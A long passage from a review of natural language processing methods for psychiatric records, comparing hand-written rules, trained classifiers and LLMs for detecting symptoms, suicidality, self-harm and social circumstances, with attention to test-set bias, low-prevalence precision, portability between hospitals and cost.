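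Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers favoured rule-based and hybrid systems largely because they are interpretable. This is the reviewers' own interpretation, since they recorded each study's data, region, task, method, clinical area and diagnosis, but not why its authors chose the method. The explanation also fits the hybrid systems poorly. One of them, the MedCAT toolkit, looks up candidate terms in a dictionary that clinicians can read, but then uses numerical word vectors, which they cannot read, to decide which medical concept each term means.

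A shortage of labelled notes probably explains the continued use of word lists at least as much as interpretability does. An expert can write a word list without the many labelled examples that a learned model needs. When Jackson and colleagues trained classifiers for 50 psychiatric symptoms, their annotators labelled 37,211 mentions, about 740 per symptom. Few hospitals can spare psychiatrists for that. The shortage matters less now that an LLM can label a note from written instructions, although a hospital still needs labelled notes to test the LLM's output.

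Privacy only partly explains why rule-based and n-gram systems are still used. It keeps hospitals from sharing notes, and the 101 studies drew on 42 medical institutions but only one public dataset. It also discourages hospitals from sending notes to a company that hosts an LLM. But a hospital can train a BERT-type model on its own machines, and it can now run an LLM there too. *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* describes how a team in Dresden used Llama-2, an LLM that anyone can download, on a computer inside the hospital to look for suicidality in 100 psychiatric admission notes.

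The evidence on cost is thin. Rao and colleagues call rules cost-effective without comparing any costs, and they describe LLMs as having both high computational efficiency and high computational demands. Cost could matter a great deal at scale. According to *LUCI*, a page from the NIHR Maudsley BRC, the research centre attached to the South London and Maudsley trust, one of the trust's tools processes more than 1.7 million documents a day, or about 20 a second. Ordinary servers can match word patterns at that speed, but an LLM would need far more hardware.

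Two institutions also supplied the records for about a third of the studies. Twenty-four studies used records from the Maudsley, and nine used records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. Even if all 33 used rules or hybrids, 37 of the other 68 studies (54%) would still have done so. These two institutions therefore cannot account for the whole pattern, but they may have made it look much stronger than it is.

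Some decisions about methods are counted more than once because later studies reuse existing data. Rao and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025, on the early signs of severe mental illness and the prediction of psychosis, whose symptom data came from TextHunter, a tool that Maudsley researchers published in 2014. The researchers on such a study may never have considered whether to use rules or a transformer, since the symptom data already existed and using them kept the results comparable with earlier work.

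### How the Maudsley builds an application

CRIS, the Maudsley's research copy of its records, is the best-documented case. Since about 2009, staff have written programs, called applications, that each extract one kind of fact from the notes. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *CRIS NLP Applications Library* lists more than 80, covering symptoms, drug use, treatments, test results and social circumstances such as living alone.

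Staff build many of the symptom applications with TextHunter. For apathy, they use it to find sentences containing the search string "apath*", and annotators label a share of them. "Continues to demonstrate apathy" counts as the symptom, but "denied apathy", a warning that a drug may cause apathy, and a person's name containing the string do not. TextHunter uses the labelled sentences to train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates true mentions from the rest. The classifier uses the words around the keyword, their parts of speech, and the findings of ConText's rules. Staff then test it on sentences it has not seen.

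Jackson and colleagues used this method in CRIS-CODE, a project to extract the symptoms of schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder. They report a median F1 of 0.88 for 46 symptoms, but the median covers only the 43 for which they used a classifier. Of the other three, catalepsy and echopraxia (copying another person's movements) were so rare that annotators could read every mention, and for mutism the keyword alone was accurate enough. Four further symptoms failed. One was poor motivation, because staff write about patients' motivation in many contexts, though the library now has an application for it.

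They also ran ConText's rules without the classifier:

| Median across 43 symptoms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConText rules with classifier | 90% | 85% | 0.88 |
| ConText rules alone | 84% | 98% | 0.91 |

The rules alone had a higher median F1 than the hybrid, but the means were almost equal, at 0.79 for the rules and 0.80 for the hybrid. Adding the classifier removed many false mentions but also some true ones. Jackson and colleagues accepted this because they wanted precision, and the hybrid reached at least 85% precision for 38 symptoms, compared with 23 for the rules alone. They suggest that ConText may have done worse on British notes because its developers had American ones in mind. The institution that supplied the most studies to the review by Rao and colleagues gave up some interpretability for precision, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that interpretability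 was the main attraction.

The library suggests that this was the usual choice. Of its first 14 symptoms in alphabetical order, from aggression to delusions, 12 have a machine-learning application and two a rule-based one. Each entry gives the method, examples of what counts, the agreement between annotators, precision and recall, and how often the application runs, which is usually monthly. Agreement appears as Cohen's kappa, on which 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect. Some entries:

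| Application | Method | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Machine learning | 85% | 91% | 75% |
| Anxiety | Rule-based | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Apathy | Machine learning | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| Cognitive impairment | Rule-based | 40% to 99%, depending on the type | 96% | 92% |
| Concrete thinking | Machine learning | 83% | 84% | 41% |

Few hospitals publish this much about their software, but the tests are small, and most used 100 random documents. If the precision for aggression was measured on 100 flagged mentions, the true figure could be between about 84% and 95%. Some scores also fall when staff judge patients instead of single mentions. Precision for apathy was 93% per mention but 73% in a check of 30 documents from patients with depression, and for cognitive impairment it fell from 96% to 78%. One likely reason is that a long record is more likely to contain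 a false mention, and one can be enough to mislabel the patient.

Staff measure recall only on documents that they find by keyword, so a symptom described in other words does not count as missed. Jackson and colleagues defend their narrow keywords by arguing that clinicians learn to record symptoms in standard terms. Non-standard wording may still be one reason their applications found no symptoms in the discharge summaries of 13% of the 7,962 patients with severe mental illness.

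Rule-based applications are not always open to inspection. The library publishes the search strings for its machine-learning applications, but lists the search terms for the rule-based anxiety application as "available on request".

### Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts

Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, built a rule-based application to detect suicidal thoughts in CRIS records and a machine-learning one to detect suicide attempts. They wrote rules for suicidal thoughts because "suicidal ideation" is a standard term that clinicians use when they record its presence or absence. Clinicians describe attempts in many more ways, so the team compiled a longer list of terms and trained a TextHunter classifier.

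The attempt classifier at first did badly. In a check of 100 mentions it had a recall of 98.3% but a precision of only 66.7%, because it flagged headings such as "History of previous suicide attempts" and questionnaire items such as "Have you ever attempted suicide?" The team could have labelled more notes and trained it again. Instead they wrote a rule-based filter to remove such mentions, and then tested each application on 500 mentions:

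| | Found | Falsely flagged | Missed | Rightly passed over | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation (rules) | 265 | 24 | 37 | 174 | 91.7% | 87.8% |
| Suicide attempts (classifier and filter) | 381 | 79 | 7 | 33 | 82.8% | 98.2% |

Both systems have an F1 of 0.90, but the ideation rules are much better at telling true mentions from false ones. Of the 500 mentions in the attempt test, 388 were real attempts, so a program that flagged every mention would have had a precision of 77.6%. The hybrid's precision was only five points higher. It rejected 33 of the 112 false mentions, while the ideation rules rejected 174 of 198. The ideation test was easier in one way, though. It contained only mentions that matched "suicid* ideat*", so missing a phrase such as "wants to end it all" did not lower the score.

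Fernandes and colleagues consider ease of adjustment the main novelty of both tools. A team can add a misspelling or a local phrase to the word list in minutes. They are less sure about the classifier, noting that some researchers find such models too complex for untrained users to understand or edit. In this work, the readable rules helped the developers, who had to find the error and write the filter without clinicians' involvement.

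### From research to patient care

Most CRIS applications serve research, so a wrong label may distort a statistic but does not change anyone's care. Researchers apply to an oversight committee for access, the records are anonymised, and patients can opt out. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Library of production-ready applications* (2024) defines an application as "in production" when its description and evaluation are good enough for use across the trust's records. This does not mean clinicians use it to treat patients.

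The trust's main tool for using notes in care is VIEWER, which Wang, Codling and colleagues (2024) present as a framework for displaying data from mental health records. It extracts facts from the notes and shows them to clinicians on dashboards for a single patient, a clinician's caseload or everyone the trust serves. Rao and colleagues class it as a hybrid that detects symptoms and treatments by matching patterns. The trust has since renamed it LUCI (Locating Useful Clinical Information), and a £1.7 million grant from the Maudsley Charity in 2024 paid for wider use. It now has 1,900 users and regular users in 47 community teams.

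In the pilot, VIEWER found every medicine that human reviewers had found in patients' records, plus four they had missed, and cut the time for a medication review from one or two hours to between 10 and 20 minutes. NIHR Maudsley BRC also credits the platform with raising the share of community patients who receive all six recommended physical health checks from 17.7% to 33.6%. These figures come from the organisation that built the tool, and the rise in health checks was reported without a comparison group, so other efforts to improve physical care may account for part of it.

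VIEWER mostly extracts information that clinicians can check against the notes, so its success is weak evidence that clinicians need interpretable models. One of its dashboards, which identifies patients with early signs of relapse, comes closer to prediction.

Neural networks are also used in patient care. At the University of Wisconsin Hospital, a general hospital, software checks notes during a patient's stay for signs of opioid misuse and recommends referral to an addiction specialist when it finds them. It uses a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters along the sequence of words and is an older design than the transformer. In earlier tests, the network outperformed a rule-based approach to the same task. Before the hospital introduced the software, staff asked a single screening question about "marijuana or other recreational drug use", and doctors called in a specialist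 when they saw fit.

*Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) compared a period of usual care with a later period in which the screening software ran. The trial's registration, in Veeva's *natural language processing for screening opioid misuse*, lists an enrolment of 47,502 patients. According to the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, the software was as effective as doctors alone at starting specialist consultations. Patients who saw a specialist after a software alert had 47% lower odds of returning to hospital within 30 days than patients whom doctors referred without an alert. The university estimates that this saved nearly $109,000.

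The finding on consultations means only that the software did no worse than doctors, not that more patients got help. The finding on readmissions is harder to interpret, because the hospital did not assign patients to the two periods at random and the software may have picked out patients who were less ill than those doctors noticed. Even so, the evidence is stronger than VIEWER's, and it concerns an opaque model. It supports Alex London's view that good results can justify following a system that no one can explain. The alert also carries little risk, since it leads only to a consultation, in which the specialist can ask the patient about opioids. An alert that led directly to a detention or a refusal of treatment would need much more support.

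### How rules travel between hospitals

Hospitals could save effort by sharing rules, since a word list contains no patient data. Cusick, Velupillai and colleagues (2022), in *Portability of natural language processing methods to detect suicidality from clinical text*, tested this with two rule-based systems that extend NegEx, one from King's College London, written for Maudsley notes, and one from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Each team ran the other's unchanged program on its own notes. The London team had two lists of context phrases, such as negations and words for the past, one much longer than the other.

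| Rule set | F1 on home notes | F1 on the other hospital's notes |
|---|---|---|
| London, 248 context phrases | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| London, 44 context phrases | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| New York, 108 context phrases | 0.87 | 0.72 |

These scores are macro-averages, the mean of the F1 for notes with suicidality and the F1 for notes without it. Cusick and colleagues summarise the London result as a fall from 0.85 to 0.68, but that compares the long list in London with the short list in New York, the better list in each place. The long list itself fell to 0.53. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two New York scores, but the error analysis confirms that the short list did better there.) The London team had adapted its phrases to its own notes, and the long list, which gained most from this in London, also lost most in New York.

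Rao and colleagues report the pairs 0.85 and 0.68, and 0.87 and 0.72, alongside a study of patients with eating disorders, but the test notes came from other patients. The test used 4,911 documents from London about 500 autistic adolescents and 837 notes from New York about 30 patients who had a diagnosis of depression or a prescription for an antidepressant.

Some of the loss comes mainly from a difference in definitions. The London rules look for any mention of suicidality, past or present, while the New York annotators counted only current suicidality. A note about an overdose ten years ago could therefore be a correct finding in London and a false alarm in New York. The London rules with the short list made 206 errors on the 837 New York notes, and 177 of them were false alarms. Most of the 29 missed cases occurred because American clinicians often write "SI" for suicidal ideation, and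 the London word list did not include that abbreviation.

In *A multisite comparison using electronic health records and natural language processing* (2023), Cliffe and colleagues applied both rule sets to notes from the first week of eating-disorder admissions, 1,126 in New York and 420 in London. They tested whether patients whose notes showed above-average suicidality were more likely to return to hospital within two years. In New York, these patients had 3.48 times the odds of a psychiatric readmission for something other than the eating disorder (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 5.99). In London they had 1.34 times the odds, but the confidence interval (0.75 to 2.37) was consistent with no difference.

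The patients or services may really differ between the two cities. The London sample was also smaller, and the two intervals overlap slightly. But the earlier test suggests that the rules may have made different errors on each hospital's notes, which can weaken a real association or create a false one. Finding out which explanation is right would require labeling a sample of eating-disorder notes from both hospitals.

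Cusick and colleagues did not test a learned model, so their results do not show whether a transformer would have kept more of its accuracy at a new site. Moving even simple rules took considerable work. The two teams met at least ten times over five months to agree on definitions, software versions and file formats, although running the programs was then easy. Once someone has read the errors, a missing abbreviation takes one line to add, but even that line needs a local check, because doctors write "SI" for the sacroiliac joint as well as for suicidal ideation. The Maudsley has staff to retest its applications and aims to update its library at least twice a year. A hospital that copies the rules without such a team will have to find further missing abbreviations itself.

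## Accuracy tests on clinical notes: finding what the clinician wrote

Hospitals that write rules for their own notes avoid most of the loss in accuracy that comes from moving rules between sites, but a transformer might still do better. Three studies have run hand-written rules and LLMs on the same notes, with conflicting results. Patra and colleagues looked for social support and social isolation in psychiatric notes from two New York hospital systems, Mount Sinai and Weill Cornell. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, looked for facts about patients' housing, work, money, food, insurance, social contact and exercise in notes from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, looked for symptoms and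 other psychiatric concepts in Spanish-language records from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia.

The F1 scores below are macro-averages, which give a rare category the same weight as a common one. The F1 score for the Boston rules is an estimate from their average precision (0.96) and recall (0.68).

| Notes | Rules | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.89 | 0.39 with instructions only, 0.65 after fine-tuning |
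| Weill Cornell | 0.85 | 0.38 with instructions only, 0.82 after fine-tuning |
| Mass General Brigham | about 0.80 | 0.89 with instructions and five examples |
| Manizales | 0.85 | 0.60 with instructions only, 0.74 with examples, 0.86 after fine-tuning |

The studies used very different LLMs. The New York team used FLAN-T5-XL, a small model from 2022, while the Boston team used GPT-5 and six other OpenAI models. The Colombian figures are the best results from 11 models that a hospital can download and run itself. But the strength of the LLM explains only part of the pattern.

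### When the test follows the rule book

Patra and colleagues did not expect their rules to perform best. When they read through the errors, they found that the rules and the human annotations were based on the same instructions. The team had developed the lexicon and the annotation guidelines together, and the guidelines required annotators to mark the phrases in the lexicon. The gold standard was therefore likely to count phrases in the lexicon as correct and to omit phrases that were not in it.

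The annotation guidelines were deliberately narrow. Annotators marked only explicit statements, so "boyfriend" or "living alone" did not count without further context. They did not count psychotherapy as emotional support, because almost every psychiatric note at Mount Sinai would then have qualified. The LLM kept closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. One note described a woman who felt suicidal because she had no friends and no boyfriend. The annotators and the rule-based system labeled her as lacking a social network. The LLM did too, but it also labeled her as lonely, which counted as an error.

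Some answers counted as errors were better than the gold standard. When a note said that a charity was paying the patient's rent, only the LLM recognised this as practical support. The team published 11 sentences that the systems or the annotators had got wrong, and judged the LLM more correct than the gold standard in three of them. They chose the sentences as illustrations, so three in 11 is not an error rate. In another of the sentences, the rules recorded a social network for a patient whose three close friends had died, because "close friends" was on the list. The LLM also made mistakes, such as counting a supervisor's help with an insurance appeal as support for the patient, when the supervisor had been helping the person who wrote the note.

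The narrow rule book also helps explain why the LLM did so much worse at Mount Sinai. The notes there came from inpatient and emergency psychiatric care, where clinicians describe a patient's social life at length, and 75% of them mentioned social support, compared with 52% at Weill Cornell. They therefore contained more remarks that the LLM detected but the rule book didn't cover. At Weill Cornell, the LLM was better than the rules at finding social support (0.81 against 0.74) but worse at finding isolation (0.82 against 0.94).

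The rules' higher score is fair if researchers want exactly what the rule book defines. Even after fine-tuning, the LLM tended to follow ordinary usage instead. It kept treating a shortage of spending money as a lack of practical support, although the team had labelled that example irrelevant. But a score of 0.89 does not show what share of isolated patients the rules would find, and Patra and colleagues warn that they may have fitted the rules too closely to notes from these two hospitals. They also removed form headings such as "lacks social support: yes/no/unknown" from the notes before testing. Another hospital would have to remove its own headings, or the rules would flag every blank form.

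The team also tried two learned models at Weill Cornell. On a fifth of the data, a support vector machine reached an F1 of 0.60 and a BERT-type model reached 0.61. The support vector machine used numerical word vectors because TF-IDF scores had worked even worse. The researchers blamed the low scores on the small number of labelled mentions.

### Facts with one name and facts with many

Wang, Kabir and colleagues had annotators label 226 short passages from 171 patients, first by seven broad areas, such as housing, and then by 23 finer categories, such as public housing. In the broad areas, GPT-5 was as precise as the rules (0.96) but had a recall of 0.84, against their 0.68. In the finer categories the rules were less precise as well:

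| | Found | Falsely flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 159 | 79 | 163 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 272 | 37 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model | 283 | 37 | 39 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The rules failed mostly because of gaps in their lexicon. They did not recognise "Section 8", a US rent subsidy, or classify a patient who owns several homes as having secure housing. They also misclassified eating problems caused by a stomach condition as a lack of food. The GPT models correctly linked "needs WIC", a reference to a food programme for mothers and young children, to a possible shortage of food. But they missed a patient's involvement in a church community, which the rules counted as social contact.

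The best LLM for the finer categories, o4-mini, made different mistakes. It sometimes assigned a label on weak evidence, failed to apply a definition in its instructions, or confused the past with the present. A developer can easily fill a gap in a lexicon, but when an LLM fails to apply a definition, the developer can only reword the instructions and rerun the whole test.

The most accurate system in the broad areas combined rules with an LLM. It took the majority answer from o4-mini run with strict, balanced and liberal instructions, then added any label the rules found. This raised F1 to 0.92, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.90. The gain may be small, because only 32 of the 402 labels came from the rules alone and the 95% confidence interval for F1 (0.89 to 0.94) overlaps with the interval for GPT-5 alone (0.86 to 0.92). Accepting a label only when the rules and the LLM agreed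 raised precision to 0.99 but cut recall to 0.60. Researchers have also combined rules and LLMs in other ways, such as having one check the other's output.

In Colombia, LLMs matched an existing rule-based system only after they were fine-tuned on a hospital's records. Frydman-Gani and colleagues asked each model whether a given document mentioned a given concept, for 109 concepts in 358 documents. With instructions alone, most models found the mentions but also produced many false positives. Aya-8B found 89% of the mentions, but only 13% of its flags were right. Giving the models up to five example phrases helped most of them. Fine-tuning on 1,477 documents that a psychiatrist and a psychologist had annotated raised the best three to a score of 0.86, against 0.85 for the rule-based system's hand-written patterns. The developers of the patterns had used the same annotated records, so both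 methods depended on the clinicians' labels.

These averages combine very different results for individual concepts. The patterns beat every fine-tuned LLM on nine concepts, including cocaine and electroconvulsive therapy, for which clinicians use only two or three set expressions. Electroconvulsive therapy appeared in the test notes as "TECAR" or "TEC-AR". Both spellings were in the training documents, yet the typical fine-tuned LLM had an F1 of 0, while the patterns had an F1 of 1. Every fine-tuned LLM beat the patterns on ten other concepts, including memory problems and change in weight, which clinicians describe in many ways. Fernandes and colleagues had made the same distinction at the Maudsley when they wrote rules for "suicidal ideation" and trained a classifier for suicide attempts.

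The Colombian test was easier than real use because it scored whether a symptom was mentioned, not whether it was current, denied or a relative's. Rules often get this wrong. LLMs can too, and Frydman-Gani and colleagues say that a hospital should not read the raw output as a list of the patient's current symptoms. They also tested the fine-tuned LLMs at a second Colombian psychiatric hospital, where F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16, generally less for the larger models. They reported no scores for the patterns there, so the study can't show whether LLMs keep their accuracy at a new hospital better than rules do.

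The patterns also helped to train one of the LLMs. The team wanted a model they could publish without exposing patient data, so they had an LLM write invented notes around short symptom phrases from the real records, and fine-tuned another model on these notes. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of only 0.49. The invented notes also mentioned symptoms that no one had asked for, which had no labels. Once the pattern-based system had labelled these symptoms, F1 rose to 0.79.

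### A local LLM against a trained classifier

A hospital that decides against a rule-based system can choose between a small transformer trained for one task and an LLM that follows written instructions. Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, using notes from Oxford Health, an NHS mental health trust. The smaller model was RoBERTa, a version of BERT. The LLM was Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory inside the trust's secure system. The researchers did not test a rule-based system.

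Two specialists in self-harm research labelled 1,352 notes, recording whether the patient had actually self-harmed and whether this was in the past 90 days, earlier, or at an unclear time. Thoughts and plans did not count. The researchers set aside 268 notes for the test and used the rest to train RoBERTa or to refine Gemma's instructions. The table gives F1 scores, with RoBERTa trained on half of the remaining notes and then on all of them:

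| Label | RoBERTa, 542 notes | RoBERTa, 1,084 notes | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm present | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Self-harm absent | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| In the past 90 days | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| More than 90 days ago | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Time unclear | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Weighted average | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

(The paper's abstract gives RoBERTa's average F1 as 0.85, but in the detailed results that number is its precision.)

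Gemma's advantage was largest for the rare labels. Only 90 of the 1,352 notes described self-harm more than 90 days earlier, and 77 gave no clear time, too few for RoBERTa to learn from. Kormilitzin and colleagues describe the comparison with the RoBERTa trained on 542 notes as like for like, because Gemma also used 542. But they checked Gemma's instructions on the other 542 before the final test, so the RoBERTa trained on all 1,084 is the fairer comparison. Even Gemma scored poorly on timing, partly because timing is hard to judge. The two specialists agreed less about it (kappa 0.71) than about whether self-harm had happened (0.86).

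RoBERTa did slightly better than Gemma when the researchers simplified the task to separating recent self-harm from everything else. Its weighted F1 was 0.93 against 0.91, and its F1 for the recent cases alone was 0.81 against 0.74. There were only 51 recent cases, and the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers had also retrained RoBERTa for the new task but kept Gemma's original instructions. A trained classifier remains a good choice for a single question with a few hundred labelled examples of each answer.

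Neither model is interpretable, but the researchers required Gemma to quote the text that supported each label, which a clinician can check as easily as a phrase matched by a rule. The fine-tuned LLMs in Colombia also returned the words behind each label. Frydman-Gani and colleagues point out that quotations make an output easier to inspect but don't fully explain how the model reached it. Clinicians can't find missed cases by checking quotations, though, and Gemma sometimes overlooked a brief mention of self-harm in a long account of a patient's life. It also mistook standard risk-assessment wording for a real event, much as the Maudsley's classifier for suicide attempts did at first.

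With enough labelled notes, a much simpler model can do well. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* describes an n-gram system that detects self-harm in triage notes, which staff write when a patient arrives. The researchers developed it on 319,288 notes, calculating TF-IDF scores for runs of one to three words and keeping the most useful 2%. They then used gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. The system's AUC was 0.99, and remained 0.99 on later notes and on about 317,000 notes from another site. Few psychiatric services have close to 300,000 labelled notes. Developers can list the phrases such a model uses, but following hundreds of trees is much harder than adding up one column of weights.

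### What notes add to codes and tick boxes

For some purposes a hospital may not need to read the notes at all. *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reports a comparison by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had annotators review 3,828 emergency visits by patients aged 6 to 17 with mental health problems. In 46% of the visits, the patient had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide, prepared to do so, or self-harmed. The researchers then trained random forests to identify these visits from different parts of the record:

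| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic codes and the main complaint | 0.865 |
| The same, plus a suicide screening questionnaire | 0.935 |
| All structured data | 0.965 |
| Notes only, read by three different methods | 0.956 to 0.970 |
| All structured data, plus an LLM's scores for the notes | 0.977 |

Codes alone worked worst for children whom clinicians may not think of as suicidal. The AUC was 0.68 for Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12 and 0.57, little better than chance, for patients with an intellectual disability. Adding the other structured data and the LLM's scores raised these to about 0.97 and 0.93. The groups were small, but the improvement is large enough to matter to anyone who counts self-harm cases from codes.

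The gap between the notes and the full set of structured data was much smaller, and the best method for reading notes was not significantly better than the structured data. The annotators had used both sources when they labelled the visits, which may have helped the structured data a little. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit from screening answers, medication records and other fields that a clinician can read directly, although a random forest with more than 50 inputs is hard to follow.

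The best method that used only notes turned each sentence into a list of numbers with a small transformer, found the five most similar sentences in a separate hand-labelled set, and averaged their labels. Its AUC was 0.970, against 0.962 for Llama 3.3, an LLM with 70 billion parameters. A clinician could read the five sentences behind a score, but could not see why the network treated them as similar. The researchers tested no hand-written rules or n-gram models, so the study does not show how the accuracy of those methods would have compared.

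### How the choice of test notes affects recall

Most of these studies did not test their systems on a random sample of notes, because self-harm or loss of housing appears in only a small share of a hospital's records. If 2% of notes mention self-harm, experts would have to read about 5,000 random notes to find 100 that do. Researchers instead use a program to choose notes likely to contain the fact, and experts label those. If the program misses a note, that note never enters the gold standard, so the systems being tested aren't penalized for missing the fact in it.

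Wang, Kabir and colleagues used their own rules to choose the 226 passages. The rules still had a recall of only 0.68 because they often missed a second or third fact in a passage. They had found at least one match in nearly every passage, but the passages contained about 1.8 facts each, in the broad areas. The test excluded passages in which the rules matched nothing, so 0.68 is probably too high for ordinary notes. The researchers call the rules' score an optimistic upper bound.

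The selection also affects the recall figures for the LLMs. If the rules pass on only 70% of the relevant facts in a hospital's notes, an LLM that finds 84% of the facts it sees will find only 59% of the total. An LLM that read every note might find many more, and its lead over the rules would then be wider than in the published scores. The team did test the LLM on 500 passages that the rules had not selected, and it raised few false alarms. But only 42 of the passages contained a relevant fact, too few to give a reliable figure for recall.

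Two thirds of the gold standard at Weill Cornell also came from searches with the lexicon, which probably added to the rules' advantage there. The Maudsley's keyword-based recall tests have the same weakness.

Kormilitzin and colleagues avoided this bias towards notes with standard wording by using an LLM instead of keywords to choose their notes. A small version of Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, read the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients and flagged 11,655 notes, from which the researchers took a random sample. But the small model may miss some of the same types of note as the large one. Those notes would never reach the test, so the large model's recall would look better than it is. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but argue that if the test strongly favoured Gemma, RoBERTa should not have won the simpler task. That is some evidence against a large bias, but a small one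 could remain. A few hundred notes chosen entirely at random would be a better check.

### Why precision falls when the condition is rarer

The choice of notes affects precision too, because precision depends on how common the condition is. Specificity is the share of notes without the condition that a system correctly passes over, and prevalence is the share of all notes that have it. The three are related as follows:

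precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the Oxford test, Gemma 3 had a recall of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.97. If a trust ran it on 10,000 ordinary notes, of which 200 (2%) mentioned self-harm by the patient, it would find 184 of the 200. It would also wrongly flag 294 (3%) of the other 9,800. Only 184 of its 478 alerts would be correct, a precision of 0.38.

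| Share of notes with self-harm | True alerts per 10,000 notes | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (as in the Oxford sample) | 2,852 | 207 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 920 | 270 | 0.77 |
| 2% | 184 | 294 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 92 | 297 | 0.24 |

The precision in the first row is close to the 0.92 that Kormilitzin and colleagues reported. The assumed 2% is plausible for a mental health trust. Patients at Oxford Health had about 119 notes each on average, so the 1,000 patients in the sample probably had about 119,000 notes. If 31% of the 11,655 flagged notes described real self-harm, those would be about 3,600 notes, or 3% of the total.

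The precision estimate of 0.38 may be too low, because the large Gemma's specificity on ordinary notes may be higher than 0.97. It was tested on notes that resembled accounts of self-harm, since the small Gemma had already removed most of the easy cases, such as administrative notes. If the large one wrongly flagged only 0.5% of ordinary notes, it would raise 49 false alarms and its precision would be 0.79. No one has measured its specificity on ordinary notes.

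A trust could also copy the study's design, using the small model to choose notes and the large one to read only those. Precision should then stay near 0.92 on similar patients, because the test notes were a random sample of those the small model had flagged. Recall would be lower than 0.92 because the small model misses some notes, and how many it misses is also unknown.

AUC does not reveal this problem, because it ignores how rare cases are. The n-gram system for triage notes had an AUC of 0.99, but the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.85. That curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and random guessing would give an area about equal to the prevalence. The AUC of 0.977 for young people in emergency departments has the same limitation. Nearly half of the visits in that test were cases, and precision would drop if a hospital ran the system on every child, including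 those who came in with a fever or a broken arm.

A researcher looking for study patients might still accept 478 alerts, since reading them takes far less time than reading 10,000 notes. But if a hospital sent each alert to a busy ward team, staff would soon start ignoring them.

### Newer models and their cost

Current LLMs are stronger than any in these comparisons. *MedicalBench* (2026) tests whether a model can judge if a long medical note documents a particular condition, including when the note only implies it. GPT-4.1, one of the weaker models in the Boston study, had an F1 of 0.47, GPT-5 had 0.55, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both reached 0.62. The notes are from general medicine. The task is still difficult, as no model reached 0.70, but AI companies have since released stronger models. A rule-based system improves only when someone edits it, so a comparison made today would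 probably favour LLMs more than the published ones do, especially for facts that clinicians describe in many ways.

Privacy rules can keep psychiatric services from using the strongest models. The Boston team could use OpenAI's models through a protected cloud service that its hospital group controlled, but the teams in Oxford and Colombia used models they could run themselves. These are usually weaker, although they are improving too.

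These studies also supply some of the cost figures that the review by Rao and colleagues lacked. Wang, Kabir and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 cost $0.029 per passage and o4-mini $0.008. At that price, o4-mini would read a million passages for about $8,000. Reading them one at a time would take about 102 days, but OpenAI's models can process many passages at once, which would shorten this considerably. In Colombia, an LLM with 70 billion parameters took 81 seconds to check 100 documents for one concept, so checking them for all 109 concepts would take about two and a half hours. The fine-tuned models avoid much of this time by listing every concept in one reading. The Boston team saved money by having the rules choose the passages.

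## Accuracy tests on prediction: judging a person's condition or future from text

LLMs beat word lists at finding facts that clinicians word in many ways, but this ability helps less when the text does not contain the answer. Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found this in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, when they tried to predict depressive symptoms at age 23 from essays the same people wrote at 11. The writers belong to a British study that has followed people born in one week of March 1958. At school in 1969 they had 30 minutes to describe the life they imagined having at 25, and wrote about 200 words on average. Twelve years later they answered 24 yes-or-no questions about emotional and bodily symptoms. A score of 8 or more counted as probable depressive symptoms, which is a reason for further assessment and not a diagnosis. Of the 7,226 people with complete records, 497 (6.9%)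 reached that score.

The researchers compared models given only the essay with a logistic regression given only six facts from childhood: the child's sex, the father's social class, whether a parent had a psychiatric illness, the child's score on an ability test, and two teacher ratings, one for problems such as withdrawal and one for problems such as hostility. The test set included 1,446 people, of whom 99 had symptoms at age 23.

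| Model | What it used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Six childhood facts | 0.737 |
| Best of seven transformers (BioBERT) | Essay | 0.670 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Essay | 0.644 |
| Four LLMs with instructions only | Essay | 0.54 to 0.57 |

The most accurate model was also the easiest to follow, since it has only six weights. But it was more accurate because it had better information, including the judgement of a teacher who knew the child. TF-IDF and the transformers used the same essays, so they allow a comparison of methods of reading text, and the difference between them was small. When the researchers trained each transformer five times, the average AUCs ranged from 0.637 to 0.671, compared with 0.644 for TF-IDF.

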